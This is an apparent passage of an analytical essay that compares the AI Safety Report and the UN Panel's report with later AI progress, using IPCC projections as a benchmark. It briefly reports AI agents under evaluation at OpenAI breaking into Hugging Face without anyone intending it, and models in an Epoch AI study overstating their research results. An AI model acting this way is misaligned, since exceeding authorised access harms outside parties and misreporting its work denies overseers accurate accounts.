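Brysse and colleagues' other examples are mixed. The 2007 assessment clearly understated the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, which shrank far faster than any of its models had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The article's point about emissions has held up poorly. Carbon dioxide emissions were tracking the highest scenarios at the time, but many researchers now consider the very-high-emissions path implausible.

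The IPCC may not have been cautious enough about hurricanes. In 2007 it judged that humans had "more likely than not" contributed to the increase in intense storms. In 2010 ten experts with a wide range of opinions found it uncertain whether the changes exceeded natural variability, and the IPCC's special report on extreme events later expressed only low confidence in the link. The IPCC's 1990 assessment also projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred, according to an analysis by Roger Pielke Jr.

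There is good evidence that projections were too low for ice, on land and at sea, and for sea level in the 2001 and 2007 assessments, but not for global temperature. Scientific restraint is hard to square with this pattern, because it should have lowered the temperature projections too. A simpler explanation is that models of warming included the main processes while models of ice sheets lacked some, and leaving out a process that adds to a harm makes a projection too low.

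Restraint could still determine how authors handle gaps in a model. Brysse and colleagues interviewed Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios were worse than what the report contained. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought every IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

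Ozone researchers had a reason to think this way. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then promised no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell". Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur in the winter of 2010 to 2011. Two interviews and one episode cannot show how often authors who lack a model choose the milder option, but they make it plausible that this happens.

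### What the AI Safety Report stated about capabilities

It is hard to test whether the early editions of the AI Safety Report were too cautious. The interim report of May 2024 described experts as divided over the pace of progress, and no outcome could contradict that. The January 2025 edition needed a note about OpenAI's o3 model added before publication. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments had largely followed the rapid trajectories outlined in that edition, but they were assessing their own report.

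The February 2026 edition made firmer claims. It listed five things that most experts agreed AI could not do: carry out multi-day projects independently, solve mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight, very reliably avoid false statements, do useful robotic work such as housework, and perform as well in languages with little digital presence as in English. The claim about novel insight is the most clearly out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximate computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the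 core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, with no human input.

The report itself contains some evidence for a stronger claim. A few pages after the list, it notes that AI systems had already discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. It adds that such advances often depended less on the models than on how researchers had built the systems around them. That caveat is fair, but it does not justify telling policymakers that AI cannot solve problems requiring new ideas.

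Bengio and colleagues also published a forecast by experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of correctly answering 55 percent of the undergraduate-level questions on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and the same chance of answering 75 percent of them by 2030. By the middle of 2026 the best published score was 88 percent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's figure covers three levels of difficulty, so the two sets of questions may differ, but including harder levels should have made a high score less likely. The experts had put the later milestone about four years too late. Bengio and colleagues did not make this forecast, but they chose to feature it.

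### Software tasks and the pace of progress

The February edition projected progress on software work using a doubling time of seven months. Leading systems succeeded about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and Bengio and colleagues expected them to handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030 if the trend held. At that pace, systems would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months, in the spring of 2028. The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, which would move that date up to the middle of 2027.

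The faster pace began more than a year before the edition's evidence cut-off, so some of it was already visible in the data. This is the clearest case of caution in the February edition, although a change of pace is hard to tell from chance when only a few new models have appeared. By December 2026 leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than 80 percent, and the difference is large: in late 2025 the best systems managed tasks of just over two hours half the time, but only 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time.

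One of the four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD prepared for the same edition has already proved wrong. In "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take humans hours, but little more than they could in 2025. Bengio and colleagues called all four scenarios plausible and found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. Including a plateau was reasonable in February 2026, but the list gave it the same standing as continued rapid progress, even though Bengio and colleagues wrote that current trends pointed to further improvement.

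A smaller sign appears in the edition's figures on computing power. The box that opens the chapter on future capabilities gives a possible 125-fold increase by 2030 in the power used to train the largest models. The text below it gives roughly 3,000-fold if current growth continues. Growth of five times a year produces the first figure in three years and the second in five, so the two are probably measured from different dates. A hurried official is most likely to see the lower figure, because it is in the box.

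### Cyberattacks and the claims that held

On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously" and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. The second claim was accurate. The closest case, in November 2025, was an intrusion in which a developer's models did 80 to 90 percent of the work while humans made the critical decisions. A few months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had intended.

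"Cannot" was stronger than the evidence allowed. Earlier, the same edition warns that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a dangerous task. If it had said only that nobody had yet reported a system doing this, the incident would have added new information without contradicting it.

Some of the edition's doubts have held up better. The edition stated that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. In November 2026 an internal Claude model found a new attack on some of the problems that underlie lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer, and a panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that it does not break the American standards.

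False statements also remain common. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, though another leading model did so on only 4 percent. Robots have improved, but mainly in factories, where the work is more orderly than housework, the example in the February list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

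### What the UN Panel stated in July

The UN Panel's Preliminary Report is only five months old, so its claims have had less time to become outdated. Its executive summary lists "executing complex or multi-step projects" among the remaining limitations of AI, which was too sweeping by the autumn. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

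The limitation was real in open-ended research. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and that both overstated their results. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The Panel's single phrase covers both this kind of project and work on conjectures, although a computer can check a proof of a conjecture, whereas developing a new training method requires judgement about which experiments are worth running.

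The Panel's list of possible future developments contains a clearer understatement. Under "short-term", the list includes "mainstream adoption of reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before answering. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written, in a report the Panel cites, that such systems had become mainstream during 2025. The Panel's members may have meant adoption by ordinary users, but they did not say so.

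The Panel was more careful with older test results. It cites a benchmark of AI research engineering on which agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. It adds that these results "represent a floor, not a ceiling" because the systems have improved since.

The Panel makes no such remark about its figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. It reports that the top score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Later results look much higher, but the conditions differ.

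| Period | Top reported score | Questions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8% | Full set | Results in the benchmark's own paper |
| Spring 2026 | 45% | Full set | The Panel does not state whether models could use tools |
| October 2026 | 68% | Refined set of 1,000 | Test by Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | Humanity's Last Exam | With tools, Anthropic's own result |

*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports the 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports the 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Tools such as web search can raise a score considerably, and the refined set leaves out questions from the original, so the scores in the column do not form a single curve. The rise is still probably too large for tools alone to explain. But it does not make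 the Panel's 45 percent cautious, because that figure was a measurement rather than a forecast, and the Panel did not claim that progress would slow.

On cyberattacks, the Panel may not have been cautious enough. It devotes a two-page box to the Claude Mythos Preview model, with examples such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a rise in security fixes in the Firefox browser from between 20 and 30 a month to 423. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Most of the Panel's examples are about finding flaws. The number of Firefox fixes suggests that this gain was real, but it may also reflect how much effort Mozilla put into the search, and the Panel does not discuss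 this possibility.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Critics of the AI reports make the opposite charge, that they overstate remote catastrophes and neglect the harms that existing systems already cause. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because of the evidence or because of who sits on the Panel. They also warn that overstating how badly existing rules fit the most advanced models could push governments toward "reckless, discretionary interventions". Their example is the American order that forced Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days in June 2026. The order shows that such interventions happen, but it came before the Panel's report, so it is not evidence that the Panel encourages them.

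The space each subject receives only partly supports the charge. One of the Panel's eight main findings is about AI agents and the risk of losing control, and another is about the difficulty of testing advanced systems. The other six deal with concentration, unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, misinformation and human rights. The finding on human rights includes an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes, and a later chapter describes software that translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The criticism that the treatment is thin is stronger, since many of these harms get a single bullet point.

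The charge fits the AI Safety Report better, because it focuses on emerging risks by design and dropped bias and privacy. In the February 2026 edition, the section on loss of control is the longest of the eight on risk, at about eight pages. The section on AI-generated content and crime, which already has many victims, has five. Together, loss of control and biological and chemical weapons take up about 30 percent of the pages on risk. Whether that is too much depends on how likely and severe those outcomes are.

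The plainest overstatement in the Preliminary Report concerns a present harm. Its main findings say there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but its own box on elections supports much less. The box describes fake recordings of politicians in two campaigns without giving evidence that they changed the result. The third case, in which a court annulled a presidential election, was about a platform's promotion of one candidate. The Panel notes that the platform disputes the findings and that a legal dispute continues.

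A report can underestimate AI capabilities and still overstate a risk, because the risk also depends on how likely those capabilities are to lead to harm. Suppose a report puts the chance that AI will soon be able to help novices build a biological weapon at 20 percent, and the chance that such help would lead to an attack at 10 percent. The overall risk is then 2 percent. If the capability is in fact certain but would lead to an attack only 1 percent of the time, the true risk is 1 percent. The report has overstated the risk by a factor of two, even though it understated the chance of the capability by a factor of five.

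Comparing AI reports with later events will tend to reveal caution about capabilities and miss exaggeration about catastrophes. Benchmark scores arrive within months, but if a report implies a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, a year without one is almost equally likely whether the true chance was 1 percent or nearly zero. Warnings about early signs are an exception, because events can test them. The incident at OpenAI bore out the laboratory findings in the Panel's July report, so the one available test on loss of control points toward understatement.

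### Few editions to judge by

The sea-level comparisons draw on several IPCC assessments and up to thirty years of measurements. The AI Safety Report has had only one interim and two full editions, and the UN Panel has published one report and one brief. Four independent statements, each equally likely to err in either direction, would all err toward caution one time in sixteen. But the misses in the February 2026 edition are not independent. Most occurred because AI improved faster in 2026 than the report expected, so they amount to little more than one observation.

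Forecasts with dates and probabilities are the best material for a longer record. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20 percent that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent, which rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.
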